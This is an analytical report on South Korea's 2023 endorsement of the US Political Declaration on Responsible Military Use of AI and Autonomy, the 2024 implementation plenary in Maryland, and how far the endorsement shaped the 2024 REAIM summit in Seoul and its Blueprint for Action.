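# South Korea and the US Political Declaration on Responsible Military AI

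## What did South Korea endorse, and when?

In November 2023 South Korea endorsed the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, a two-page text on how armed forces should develop, deploy and use AI. The United States drafted the Declaration and invited other governments to join. It contains ten measures, lettered A to J, that describe good practice, and six undertakings by endorsing states to further it. The Declaration is not legally binding. South Korea is on a list of 45 partner countries that the US State Department released on 13 November 2023, but not on a White House list of 31 countries dated 1 November.

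The Declaration covers much more than weapons. Steene and Jenks (2023) write in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* that "military AI capabilities" also include software that helps commanders make decisions, systems that combine intelligence data, and programs for payroll, recruitment and promotion. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, helped develop the Declaration, and Jenks advised the US Army on the law of war. Their commentary is a good guide to what the drafters meant, but it is hardly neutral.

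### The summit in The Hague

The State Department issued the first version of the declaration on 16 February 2023 in The Hague, at the first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Dutch foreign and defence ministries organised the summit and South Korea co-hosted it. The Government of the Netherlands (2023) counted about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and civil society.

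The summit produced its own outcome document, the Call to Action, which is easy to confuse with the Declaration. Governments that backed the Call agreed to continue a global dialogue on military AI and invited states to write national strategies and principles. A month later, *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit*, published on the law and policy site Just Security, described the Call as short on concrete measures and the American text as more specific and more ambitious. It also pointed out that neither text mentions the other. China backed the Call but was not on the list of the Declaration's supporters that the State Department published in November.

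Counts of the Call's supporters vary. The Dutch foreign minister spoke of more than 60 countries (Hoekstra (2023), in *Speech by Minister Hoekstra at the REAIM summit closing event*). *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note in the *American Journal of International Law*, gives 57. The lower figure is probably more accurate, since the note cites the published list of endorsers and Just Security gives the same total.

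In *Closing Remarks by H.E. Park Jin* (Park, 2023), South Korea's then foreign minister urged partners to support the Call to Action and announced that South Korea would host the next summit. Of the American text, he said only that Korea "appreciates the efforts of the United States" to develop a declaration, a courtesy that fell short of endorsement. According to *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (Depp, 2024), no other country publicly endorsed the February version either, and this was its main failing.

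### From twelve practices to ten measures

American officials then revised the wording so that other governments would join. They cut one of the twelve practices in the State Department's February 2023 text, moved another into the undertakings, and edited the remaining ten, which became the ten measures in the November text.

The deleted practice would have had states keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States, Britain and France had already made that commitment jointly in 2022, at a review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Depp says the practice was cut because many prospective signatories did not want to legitimise nuclear weapons by agreeing to rules for them. South Korea has no nuclear weapons, so the clause would have had little direct effect on it. But it had an obvious interest in the subject, and Park had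 raised North Korea's nuclear programme in The Hague. The public record does not show whether Seoul wanted the clause kept or dropped.

The November version split one of the practices, a promise of continued discussion, between two of the undertakings. Depp mistakenly writes that this version abandoned the promise. It did drop an attached sentence that asked states to consider how the practices should apply to their exports of military AI.

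Some of the smaller edits loosened the text:

- In February senior officials were to oversee "all" military AI with high-consequence applications. The word "all" is gone.
- In February "appropriate care" included "appropriate levels of human judgment". Only the care remains, although the measure on training still speaks of operators making informed judgments.
- In February states were to publish their principles for military AI as well as adopt and implement them. The duty to publish is gone from the measures.
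- In February states were to engineer their systems so that operators could switch them off. In November the off switch became one example of an appropriate safeguard.

Other edits in the November text added a warning about automation bias, a sentence on using AI to protect civilians, and a requirement that a state's systems be transparent to its own defence staff as well as auditable by them. The dropped references to human judgment and exports were among the more demanding parts of the first version, so Depp seems too generous in judging every change apart from the nuclear one "either a step in the right direction or exceedingly minor". South Korea endorsed the text without those references.

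### The ten measures

In plain words, states that endorse the Declaration believe that they should:

- A: have their armed forces adopt these principles and put them into practice;
- B: take steps, such as legal reviews, to keep their use of military AI within international law, and consider how AI could help them protect civilians;
- C: have senior officials oversee the development and deployment of systems with high-consequence applications, weapons among them;
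- D: work actively to reduce unintended bias;
- E: see that the people who develop, deploy and use the systems take appropriate care;
- F: build systems with methods, data sources and documentation that their own defence staff can understand and audit;
- G: train the people who use a system, and those who approve its use, to know what it can and cannot do and to guard against automation bias, the habit of going along with a machine without thinking;
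- H: give each system an explicit, well-defined use and engineer it for that use;
- I: test each system rigorously within that use and throughout its life, and monitor any system that keeps learning, so that its critical safety features do not degrade;
- J: put safeguards in place against failure, such as ways to notice unintended behaviour and to shut the system down.

"Appropriate" or "appropriately" appears in six of the ten measures (B, C, E, G, I and J). Steene and Jenks explain that, in the measures on testing and safeguards, the word means a state should do more to prevent failures with worse consequences. That is sensible in a text that has to cover both payroll software and missiles, but it also leaves each government to judge what is appropriate.

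The drafters' notes also narrow two other measures. Measure D refers to "unintended" bias because some bias is deliberate, as when an army tunes a promotion tool to favour officers with language skills. Measure F covers audits by a state's own defence personnel, and the drafters did not intend it to give anyone else access to the files. A government could therefore comply fully with F without disclosing anything about its systems to outsiders.

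### The undertakings, and what "non-binding" means

The Declaration uses "should" for the measures and "will" for the six undertakings. Endorsing states will implement the measures. They will also make their commitment to the Declaration public and release "appropriate information" about how they are implementing it. They will support other efforts to keep military AI responsible and lawful, and keep discussing the subject among themselves. They will promote the measures' effective implementation, and refine them or add new ones where they see fit. Finally, they will engage the rest of the international community, including in other forums.

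The February version had only four undertakings, and two of the current six come from its practice on continued discussion. The promise to release information about implementation is new and partly makes up for the loss of the duty to publish principles. It is probably the most useful line for judging South Korea's conduct, because readers can check whether the information has been released.

"Non-binding" means that the Declaration creates no duty under international law. Steene and Jenks state that it neither adds to nor alters a state's existing legal obligations. The law of armed conflict still binds South Korea, and an attack that breaks that law is unlawful even if an AI system helped plan it. But South Korea would break no treaty if it skipped the testing in measure I or released no information at all. The text contains no deadline for reports, no body to receive them and no procedure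 for complaints.

The endorsement still matters, even though it is not legally binding. The State Department's *Guidance on Non-Binding Documents* describes such documents as a common way to make political commitments and says they can carry "significant moral or political weight". A government that ignores one faces embarrassment and may lose some of its allies' trust.

Critics thought states could endorse the Declaration too easily. On the day the first version came out, Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, a US advocacy group, objected that any state could endorse the principles, claim to follow them and then "violate them with impunity" (Arms Control Association's *U.S. Plan for "Responsible Military Use of AI" Constructive but Inadequate* (2023)). He was legally correct, and the November revision did not address his objection. How much this matters depends on the alternative.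 Klare's colleagues wanted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons. States had discussed one in UN-linked talks since 2016, but those talks work by consensus, so a single government can block a result. A treaty from those talks would also have left out most of what the Declaration covers, because they concern lethal autonomous weapons and not military AI in general.

### An example: a surveillance tool with a second job

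Suppose a navy buys an AI tool for maritime surveillance. The tool uses radar and camera data to flag vessels that behave oddly, so that a patrol aircraft can investigate. The navy defines that use when it buys the tool, tests the tool for it and trains the operators. A year later, a commander proposes to send the same flags to a missile battery as a list of possible targets.

Measure H comes first. The engineers did not build the tool for target selection, and adding a line to the manual does not change that. The navy would have to define the new use explicitly and then find out whether the tool, as designed, can do the job. It may need a different tool.

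Measure I requires testing within the defined use, so the old test results do not carry over. If the tool wrongly flags one fishing boat in fifty, each error wastes a flight when the tool is used for surveillance, but could kill the boat's crew when it is used for targeting. The same error rate can pass the test for surveillance and fail the test for targeting, which should be much harder on Steene and Jenks's sliding scale. If the tool keeps learning from new data, the navy should also monitor it for damage to its critical safety features.

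Measure G applies to the operators and the commander who approves the new use. Both need training in how the tool fails at its new task. The operators may be the bigger worry, since people tend to stop checking after a year of mostly good flags.

Measure J covers cases where the tool fails despite precautions. The navy needs a way to notice when the tool's flags no longer make sense, and a way to cut its link to the battery quickly. The tool should also have had safeguards in its surveillance role, because Measure J is not limited to weapons, but lighter ones would have been enough.

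The four measures do not forbid the second use. A navy could go ahead if it redefined the system's use, retested the system, retrained its personnel and added safeguards, subject to the legal review in measure B and the senior oversight in measure C. Nobody outside its government would have a right to check that it had taken these steps.

### The date

The White House released the first list of endorsing states on 1 November 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris was in Britain for a summit on AI safety. It names 31 countries, including Japan, Australia and Singapore, but not South Korea or the Netherlands, the two hosts of the summit where the Declaration first appeared. Georgetown University's policy database dates the revised text to 9 November (AGORA's *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023)).

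The second list, which includes both the Republic of Korea and the Netherlands, is in a U.S. State Department (2023) release with the same title as the Declaration. The release announces that the United States and 45 endorsing states are launching the Declaration's implementation. *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (Vergun, 2023), a Defense Department news report, dates the release to 13 November. The release's reference to "ten concrete measures" leaves no doubt about which version South Korea joined.

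South Korea was therefore among the partners when implementation began, but not in the first group that Washington announced. Its endorsement became public during those twelve days, but the exact day is unknown. The government may have made the decision earlier.

The South Korean government does not appear to have published the day of its endorsement or a reason for it. Korean press coverage does not provide them either. The Asia Business Daily's *46 Countries Including South Korea and the US Urge Responsible Use* relies entirely on the State Department. Three weeks after the announcement, South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs issued a press release on a military AI conference it was hosting with the UN in Geneva. The release mentions the next REAIM summit but not the Declaration. By contrast, Japan's ambassador to the UN, Ishikane (2023), said at a ceremony for the Declaration on 13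 November that Japan "fully endorses" the text and explained why. The Japanese mission published the speech.

Neither REAIM host was on the first list, perhaps because some governments take longer to clear a text. Twelve other countries, including Austria, Greece and Türkiye, joined in the same twelve days as the hosts. The hosts may also have been wary of associating too closely with an American project just after persuading China to back the Call to Action, but that is a guess.

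The endorsement was consistent with South Korea's earlier diplomacy, since it had been working with the United States on this kind of text for at least twenty months. In May 2023, at the UN-linked talks on autonomous weapons, South Korea joined the United States and five other countries in proposing draft articles built on existing humanitarian law, according to the *American Journal of International Law* note. Most states there wanted a new binding instrument, which the United States opposed. South Korea had also co-sponsored a paper of principles and good practices with much the same group in March 2022.

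## What part did South Korea play in the implementation meetings?

In March 2024, South Korea attended the only known plenary of endorsing states and gave a briefing on how it was implementing the Declaration. It led none of the three working groups set up there. Almost nothing else about its role is public, and the process stopped in 2025.

### The plenary in Maryland

DefenseScoop's *US eyes first multinational meeting to implement new ‘responsible AI’ declaration* (2024) reports that in January 2024 American officials hoped to hold a first meeting by the middle of the year. It took place on 19 and 20 March at the University of Maryland, outside Washington, and 161 people from 60 countries attended, some of them online. The State Department organised the plenary with the Defense Department, and the university's Center for International and Security Studies at Maryland (CISSM) co-hosted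 it. The attendance figures come from CISSM's own account, *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024), and match those in a summary by the law firm Akin, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024).

Of the 60 governments, 46 had endorsed the Declaration, including the United States, and 14 came as observers, according to Breaking Defense's *US joins Austria, Bahrain, Canada, & Portugal to co-lead global push*, which draws on interviews with two of the American officials in charge. The Declaration had 54 endorsing states by then, including one that joined during the plenary, so eight apparently sent nobody.

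The meeting was private. Mallory Stewart, then the assistant secretary of state for arms control, told Breaking Defense that the aim was to let governments discuss their difficulties and questions with each other. The privacy is reasonable, since few defence ministries would publicly admit that they do not know how to test a system they have bought, but it means outsiders have to rely on what the organisers chose to describe.

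A State Department official had outlined the agenda the week before in Breaking Defense's *40-plus countries convening next week to thrash out ‘responsible AI’*. It covered everything from unmanned weapons and battle networks to generative AI and back-office software for logistics, maintenance and personnel. The organisers expected both military officers and civilians, including some from science and technology agencies. The official thought the invitations themselves had been useful because each government had to work out which of its agencies should handle the subject.

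Much of the material was American. Matthew Kuan Johnson, the chief architect of the Pentagon's Responsible AI Toolkit, presented it to the delegates and took questions. The Pentagon had put the Toolkit online in November 2023 to help its own officials apply its AI principles. A few days later, Johnson said the task was to turn high-level principles into "processes, benchmarks, test, evaluation, metrics", so that a military could demonstrate that it was following them. The Declaration does not specify how to do this.

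CISSM also describes a discussion with California congressman Ted Lieu about how hard it is to trust models whose workings are opaque even to their developers. A university researcher presented a field experiment in which several AI agents shared information and worked together. Unintended bias came up repeatedly. Biased data can lead to discrimination in civilian life, and it can also cause a military system to misidentify civilians, with deadly results.

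Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, expected little from the plenary. He told Fox News that it was "about information sharing not policymaking" and that the countries with the most worrying military AI would not be there. China, Russia, Iran and North Korea had not endorsed the Declaration. The organisers had also presented the plenary as a place to exchange model policies and good practice.

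### The working groups

The endorsing states formed three working groups to continue the work until the next plenary. Breaking Defense lists their leaders and subjects, which correspond to nine of the ten measures:

| Working group | Led by | Measures | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assurance | United States and Bahrain | H, I, J | Well-defined uses, testing, safeguards against failure |
| Accountability | Canada and Portugal | E, F, G | Appropriate care, auditable documentation, training |
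| Oversight | Austria | B, C, D | Legal reviews, senior officials, unintended bias |

Measure A, on adopting the principles, fell to no group, presumably because it covers all the others.

The United States took assurance, the most technical of the subjects. Madeline Mortelmans, then the acting assistant secretary of defense for strategy, explained that the Americans felt they had a "particular comparative advantage" there. Even the rule about defined uses, which seems simple, is easy to break. Stewart compared breaking it to lawyers using ChatGPT to write briefs and ending up citing invented cases.

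The groups were supposed to hold technical exchanges, share good practice and develop technical standards, according to Palayer and Bruun (2025) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Standards would have been the most valuable result, because they could have helped specify what words like "appropriate" mean. Palayer and Bruun mention no finished standard or other product in their account of 2024.

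South Korea's absence from the list of leaders is weak evidence of low interest. Japan, Singapore and the Netherlands did not lead a group either. Austria still had no co-leader when the plenary ended, so a position was open, but South Korea may have been busy preparing for the second REAIM summit, which it was due to host less than six months later. According to CISSM, the leaders invited all interested endorsing states to take part, so South Korea could also have joined any of the groups as an ordinary member, but no membership list appears to be public.

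### South Korea's briefing

CISSM names South Korea, Ukraine and the Netherlands among the "numerous states" that briefed the plenary on how they were developing policies and practices to implement the Declaration's principles. It does not describe what any of the three reported.

The other direct evidence is the U.S. State Department's *Digital Press Briefing with Paul Dean* (2024), in which Dean, then the second-ranking official in the department's arms control bureau, spoke to journalists from the Asia-Pacific region. He called Singapore, South Korea and Japan "key, key partners in this enterprise" and said they "gave really outstanding interventions at the plenary meeting", meaning statements from the floor. The transcript is dated May 2024, but Dean said the plenary was "last month", so he probably spoke in April.

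This praise comes from the organiser, so it is weak evidence of how much the three countries contributed. Dean told the journalists that he wanted more countries in the region to endorse the Declaration, and he had recently led a delegation to Singapore and Vietnam to discuss military AI, among other things. Complimenting Asian partners in front of the Asian press was part of his job, and he gave no example of what the three countries had contributed.

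Dean's remark is still some evidence, because a Japanese reporter had asked him about talks with China and Russia, and he brought up the three partners himself. He did not mention Australia or New Zealand, which had also endorsed the Declaration. South Korea is the only country that both he and CISSM single out for its part in the plenary, although CISSM, as co-host, is not an independent source either. It is safe to say that South Korea spoke and that the Americans were pleased, but impossible to judge whether it told the other delegates anything useful.

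Neither South Korea's foreign ministry nor its defence ministry appears to have published an account of the plenary, and the text of the briefing and the names of the delegates do not seem to be public either. It is therefore unclear whether the defence ministry, which would have to carry out most of the measures, sent anyone. The organisers wanted officers as well as diplomats to attend, so a mixed delegation is likely but unconfirmed.

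The missing text matters more than the missing names because South Korea had pledged to release information about its implementation, and it evidently had enough material for a briefing. Some of that material may have been sensitive, but publishing a short version would have been an easy way to act on the pledge.

### The side event at the United Nations

The Declaration was also the subject of a side event in New York on 29 October 2024, during the annual session of the First Committee, the UN General Assembly's committee on disarmament and international security. UN Web TV has a 72-minute recording titled "Delivering Concrete Solutions". According to its description, the event was to cover how endorsing states are working together and putting the principles into action. The description names no speakers, so South Korea's part, if any, is unknown.

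South Korea had held a side event on the REAIM summit three weeks earlier, on 7 October. Reaching Critical Will's *Calendar of events for First Committee 2024* (2024) lists it first, with South Korea as the only organiser, and the UN disarmament office (UNODA) has the same entry in its *Disarmament resolutions and decisions of the seventy-ninth session*. South Korea was clearly putting its own name and staff behind REAIM, but it could still have spoken at the event on the Declaration.

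Also on 29 October, the Pentagon opened an invitation-only forum in Virginia on responsible AI, with a demonstration of the same Toolkit. DefenseScoop's *Nearly 60 militaries now endorse U.S.-launched pledge on ‘responsible AI’* (2024) reports that participants came from NATO and Indo-Pacific countries. It quotes an Australian official but does not mention any South Koreans. The forum was the sort of practical exchange that the endorsing states had said they wanted, but it was not a meeting of those states.

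### How the process stopped

Palayer and Bruun report that 58 states had endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2024. American officials had planned a plenary every year, hosted by other endorsing states. Between plenaries, smaller groups would hold workshops, exchanges and wargames and report back. The second plenary was due in 2025, but its location had not yet been chosen.

The implementation meetings seem to have stopped in 2025. The clearest source is Just Security's *The Third Summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM)*, published in February 2026, which reports that the process had produced a plenary and working groups but stopped "with the change of administration in 2025". The article gives no exact date and cites no formal decision, and there may not have been one. The Declaration created no permanent body, so the process could have ended simply because Washington stopped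 sending invitations.

Two other accounts are consistent with this. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), the SIPRI yearbook's chapter on 2025, mentions no meeting of the endorsing states. The previous year's chapter had a section on the Declaration, but this one includes it only in a list of initiatives that the UN secretary-general had described in a report. *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, February 2026) refers to the capacity-building work "previously done" under the Declaration and describes the United States as stepping back from leadership.

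American policy changed on more than the Declaration. In October 2025 the United States voted against a UN resolution on military AI that South Korea had co-sponsored. On 9 January 2026 the Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, released a new AI strategy. According to Just Security, the strategy mentions responsible AI only in a subtitle, calls for "hard-nosed realism" in place of "utopian idealism", and restricts AI only to "any lawful use". That is a much less demanding standard than the Declaration's, because an armed force could use a system lawfully and still fall short on documentation, training or senior oversight. The administration's new National Defense Strategy also dismisses the "rules-based international order" as a "cloud-castle" abstraction.

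Both strategies came after the process had stopped, so they cannot have caused the halt and are better read as later statements of the attitude behind it. Party alone does not explain the break either. Donald Trump's second administration abandoned work that his first had helped to start, when the Pentagon adopted the AI ethics principles on which the plenary drew heavily.

The other endorsing states could have carried on without the United States. Four of them led working groups alongside it, and the United States had always intended other governments to host later plenaries. South Korea was an obvious candidate because it had just run a large summit on the same subject, but there is no sign that it or any other state offered to host. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that the REAIM summits take on some of the Declaration's capacity-building work, and an article in Just Security also describes REAIM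 as a possible replacement on practical questions.

None of these accounts mentions any government, including the United States, withdrawing its endorsement. They only cover events up to early 2026, so a withdrawal or a new meeting could have taken place between then and December. Unless it has quietly withdrawn, South Korea remains politically committed to a declaration that the United States wrote but no longer promotes.

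## Did the endorsement shape the 2024 Seoul summit?

The endorsement probably had very little effect on the summit. South Korea had agreed to host the summit nine months before it endorsed the Declaration, and its foreign minister did not mention the Declaration when he opened and closed the event. The summit's outcome document, the Blueprint for Action, shares some content with the Declaration, but most of that content was already in the Call to Action. The best evidence for influence is some wording on testing and legal reviews, but the wording on each has other likely sources.

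### The summit

South Korea's foreign and defence ministries organised the second REAIM summit in Seoul on 9 and 10 September 2024, with the Netherlands, Singapore, Kenya and the United Kingdom as co-hosts. Daum's *Seoul summit charts framework on responsible AI military use* (2024), a Korea Herald article, gives the foreign ministry's count of 1,952 participants from 96 countries, including 38 officials of ministerial rank. The organisers did not invite Russia because of its invasion of Ukraine, according to Fortune's *China refuses to sign agreement to ban AI from controlling nuclear weapons* (2024).

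The summit had three main sessions, on AI's effects on peace and security, on responsible use, and on future governance, and 47 smaller sessions, to which 62 organisations contributed. It was also partly a trade show. *Outcome of Responsible AI in Military Domain (REAIM) Summit 2024* (2024), by South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, notes with approval that Korean companies demonstrated military AI in the hotel lobby and promoted their products.

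On the second day, ministers and other government representatives held a roundtable, and the summit then adopted the Blueprint. It has 20 paragraphs in three parts that match the main sessions. Sixty-one states endorsed it. Like the Declaration, it is not legally binding and contains no penalties.

### The decision to host came first

REAIM is older than the Declaration. Kang (2023), in *Foreign minister stresses need for responsible use of AI in military domain*, traces the first summit to an accord that South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol and Dutch Prime Minister Mark Rutte signed in Seoul in November 2022. The United States issued the first version of the Declaration three months later.

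At the closing session on 16 February 2023, Park announced that South Korea would host the next summit. The endorsement followed in November, so it cannot explain why South Korea offered to host. Park gave other reasons at the time, including the threat from North Korea and his government's ambition to help write the rules for digital technology. He also cited South Korea's experience hosting a nuclear security summit in 2012 and a conference on cyberspace in 2013. At the same session, Hoekstra thanked the United States for its work on norms and South Korea for offering to host, and treated these as two separate responses to the Call to Action.

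If the two were linked, the upcoming summit may have led South Korea to endorse the declaration, rather than the reverse. This is only a guess, but a government about to host the main summit on military AI would have looked odd if it had not joined a declaration on the same subject that most of its allies had joined.

The endorsement came early enough to have influenced the content of the summit. South Korea had ten months between the two to bring ideas from the Declaration into the Blueprint, and it attended the Maryland plenary during that time. At least three of South Korea's four co-hosts, Britain, the Netherlands and Singapore, had also endorsed the Declaration by the summit.

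### What officials said about the link

The clearest official link between the two projects is a joint fact sheet that the White House released on 8 December 2023, a few weeks after the endorsement. It followed a meeting in Seoul between the two countries' national security advisers, Jake Sullivan and Cho Tae-yong. They agreed to promote "mutually reinforcing international initiatives" on AI governance, and the fact sheet's examples include both the Declaration and South Korea's hosting of REAIM.

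This shows little more than that the two governments saw the projects as compatible. The phrase is in a single bullet point of a long document mostly about semiconductors, batteries, biotechnology and quantum research. The same bullet point also covers a G7 code of conduct and two Korean events on AI in general. It presents the Declaration as an American initiative and REAIM as a Korean one, and doesn't mention that South Korea had just endorsed the Declaration. The fact sheet doesn't list either country's defence ministry among the participants.

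The other evidence comes from Lee's Reuters report on the summit, *South Korea summit announces 'blueprint' for using AI in the military*. It cites South Korean officials who said that the Blueprint covers much of the same ground as principles set out elsewhere, such as in the American declaration. That is a weaker claim than saying they had used the Declaration as a model. Lee also reports that the summit aimed for discussions that no single nation would dominate, which suggests that the hosts wanted some distance from Washington.

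Foreign Minister Cho Tae-yul, who is not the Cho of the fact sheet, did not mention the Declaration in either of his main speeches, and neither did his ministry in its statement on the outcome. In his opening remarks, he praised the "visionary leadership of the Netherlands" and thanked the other co-hosts (Cho (2024), in *Opening Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*). He also mentioned the Geneva Conventions, Stephen Hawking and a declaration on civilian AI from another summit in Seoul that May. In his closing remarks, he called the Blueprint "our collective answer to the Call to Action" (Cho (2024), in *Closing Remarks by H.E. Cho Tae-yul*).

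This silence is weak evidence, because China had sent a delegation and a host who hoped for its support had good reason not to credit an American text. But the subject was not off limits, since the Blueprint names the Declaration in paragraph 19. That paragraph lists it alongside REAIM's own regional events and expert commission, the UN-linked talks on autonomous weapons, and two UN disarmament bodies. The introduction names only the Call to Action as the Blueprint's basis.

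### The three texts compared

Similar wording in the November 2023 Declaration and the Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is weak evidence that the Declaration influenced the Blueprint if that wording already appeared in the Government of the Netherlands' *REAIM Call to Action* (2023). The comparison therefore needs to include all three texts.

| Subject | Call to Action, February 2023 | Declaration, November 2023 | Blueprint, September 2024 |
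|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Use in full accordance with international law | Steps to ensure lawful use, such as legal reviews | Lawful use; encouragement to develop legal reviews |
| Human involvement | Human responsibility, accountability and oversight | A responsible human chain of command; informed judgments by users | Human responsibility; measures on human judgement and control over force |
| Testing | A warning against adopting AI without enough testing | Rigorous testing throughout a system's life | More discussion of rigorous testing and continuous monitoring |
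| Training | Training on the limits of AI and on relying on it | Training on limits and automation bias | Staff who can understand and explain outputs; more discussion of training |
| Bias | Users who understand possible biases in data | Active steps to reduce unintended bias | Safeguards to reduce risks from biased data and algorithms |
| Safeguards | Appropriate safeguards | Ways to detect failures and shut systems down | Appropriate safeguards against malfunctions |

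The Call already contained the basic ideas on law, human responsibility, training and safeguards before South Korea endorsed any US text. It also addressed using AI to protect civilians and how far users should rely on AI, two points that the United States added to the Declaration only in November. REAIM may therefore have influenced the Declaration, though the United States could easily have thought of both points itself.

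If the Declaration influenced the Blueprint, it most likely did so on testing. The Call only warned that premature adoption could cause harm. The Blueprint refers to "rigorous testing and evaluation", continuous monitoring and national oversight, which is much closer to the Declaration's measures. But states that back the Blueprint commit themselves only to further discussion about developing such measures, a much weaker commitment than the Declaration's, which says that states should test their systems.

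The Blueprint also encourages legal reviews, as the Declaration does and the Call does not. However, RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) points out that Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions already obliges states to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. Any diplomat who worked on weapons law would have known about this older source. The wording on bias also has at least three possible sources, since Steene and Jenks note that the Declaration's measure on bias comes from a Pentagon principle and closely resembles one from NATO.

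The Blueprint is firmer than the Declaration on human involvement. It refers to human judgement and control over the use of force and adds that responsibility can never pass to a machine. The reference to human judgement did not come from the November Declaration, which no longer asked for "appropriate levels" of it.

Several of the Declaration's more practical measures have no real equivalent in the Blueprint. These include giving each system a well-defined use, letting defence staff audit the data and documentation behind it, being able to switch it off, and publishing information about implementation. A host that wanted to spread the Declaration's contents would surely have tried to include some of these, although other governments might not have agreed.

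### What the Blueprint adds

The most prominent addition, in paragraph 5, calls it "especially crucial" to keep humans in control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons. This is the strongest sign of American drafting in the Blueprint, but it closely follows a clause that the United States had cut from the Declaration before South Korea joined. The wording could have come from the February version or from the earlier joint commitment by the United States, Britain and France, and Britain was a co-host in Seoul.

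The Blueprint qualifies the clause with the words "without prejudice to the ultimate goal of a world free of nuclear weapons". This seems meant to satisfy the governments whose objections had led the Americans to drop the clause. If so, the drafters in Seoul resolved objections that the Americans had failed to resolve a year earlier. But RSIS's *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026) reports that the outcome document of the 2026 summit leaves out human control over nuclear use.

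Paragraph 5 also covers the risk that AI could help states or terrorist groups acquire weapons of mass destruction, which neither the Call nor the Declaration addresses. This was an obvious concern for South Korea, and Cho's opening speech gave preventing it as an example of a minimum safeguard. South Korea's own interests explain this part of the text better than its endorsement does. Paragraph 6 calls for controls to keep military AI away from "irresponsible actors", as long as they don't deny countries the benefits of civilian AI.

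Paragraphs 15 and 16 promise more cooperation to help countries, especially developing ones, build expertise. The Declaration has nothing comparable, but the Call had already mentioned developing countries and training. The preparations for Seoul probably made the subject more prominent. In the first half of 2024, regional workshops took place in Singapore, Istanbul, Nairobi and Santiago, along with an online event for Europe and North America. RSIS considers inclusiveness perhaps the most important feature of these events, because they gave smaller and poorer countries a chance to work out their positions.

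The Blueprint advances on the Call in some respects but is weaker on data governance, which RSIS picks out as one of the Blueprint's three most promising points. The Call affirmed that states should handle data lawfully and set up protection from the design stage, while the Blueprint mostly acknowledges a need for more discussion. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, also oversold the Blueprint when he told Reuters that it laid out what kind of risk assessments states should make. It says that risks need assessing but does not describe a method.

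### Who endorsed the two documents

The Blueprint had 61 supporters at the end of the summit, slightly more than the 58 states that had endorsed the Declaration by the end of 2024. At least three of the Blueprint's supporters therefore had not endorsed the Declaration by then.

Accounts of the summit name only some of the Blueprint's endorsers, so an exact comparison isn't possible from them. South Korea, the United States, Japan, France, Britain, Germany, Canada and Singapore supported both the Blueprint and the Declaration. Wang, who covered the Declaration's launch for the South China Morning Post, named all of these except the United States among the countries that had joined the Declaration. Known supporters of the Blueprint also include Switzerland, Sweden, Ukraine, Pakistan, Brunei and the Philippines.

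Even a complete list would not settle whether the endorsement shaped the summit, because close American allies were likely to sign both the Declaration and the Blueprint whatever the hosts put in the Blueprint. A large group of states that supported the Blueprint but avoided the Declaration would be more informative, because it would suggest that REAIM had an appeal of its own. Too few names have been published to show whether there was such a group.

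About 30 of the countries at the summit, including China, did not endorse the Blueprint. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *U.S.-China Competition Looms Large at Seoul Summit on Use of AI* (2024) also lists India and Israel among them.

### Why China declined

China does not appear to have given a reason. The day after the summit, a Chinese broadcaster asked foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning about China's attendance. According to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on September 11, 2024* (2024), she listed principles such as prudence, a "people-centered approach" and multilateralism, but did not mention the Blueprint.

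The Chinese delegation's statements in Seoul do not show an obvious disagreement either. Its leader, Ma Shengkun, called on countries to avoid miscalculation, prevent an arms race, assess risks and train their personnel, according to Global Times' *Chinese delegation elaborates on China’s principles of AI governance at summit* (2024). The Blueprint includes all of these themes in some form. Ma also asked the major powers to respect other countries' security concerns, apparently a message to Washington.

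The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada offers two explanations. Some observers suspect that China did not want limits on its military AI while it was competing with the United States and struggling to obtain advanced chips. China may also prefer to work through the UN, where it had recently won support for a resolution on AI, because it sees other forums as dominated by the West.

Neither explanation is complete, because both motives existed in 2023, when China backed the Call. The main change was that the Blueprint was more specific than the Call, which was so vague that China gave up nothing by supporting it. Beijing may have read the Blueprint's paragraph on "irresponsible actors" as a defence of American export controls. The principle of human control over nuclear weapons is a less likely obstacle, since the Chinese and American leaders publicly agreed on it in Lima two months later.

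China had also stayed out of the Declaration, but no account of the summit suggests that the Blueprint's brief mention of it affected China's decision not to endorse the Blueprint. If South Korea played down the Declaration to keep China's support, the tactic failed.

### Guidance and resources

The main criticism of the Blueprint is that it sets goals for governments but gives them little help in meeting them. Manoj Harjani, a researcher at RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore, argues that it has no guidance on implementation, no institution to support it and no commitment of resources. For example, the Blueprint encourages governments to carry out legal reviews, but few have the legal and engineering expertise to review even conventional new weapons, and AI is harder to assess because it is a general-purpose technology.

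Harjani proposed that each of the five host countries lead a working group on one subject. He also suggested that states which had endorsed the Blueprint fund REAIM's Global Commission, an expert panel that the Netherlands had set up, so that it could help with implementation. He noted that only Singapore, Brunei and the Philippines had endorsed the Blueprint in Southeast Asia.

The Declaration's endorsing states had already formed working groups of this kind in Maryland. Copying them would have been the most useful way for the endorsement to shape the summit in practice, but the Blueprint contains nothing like them.

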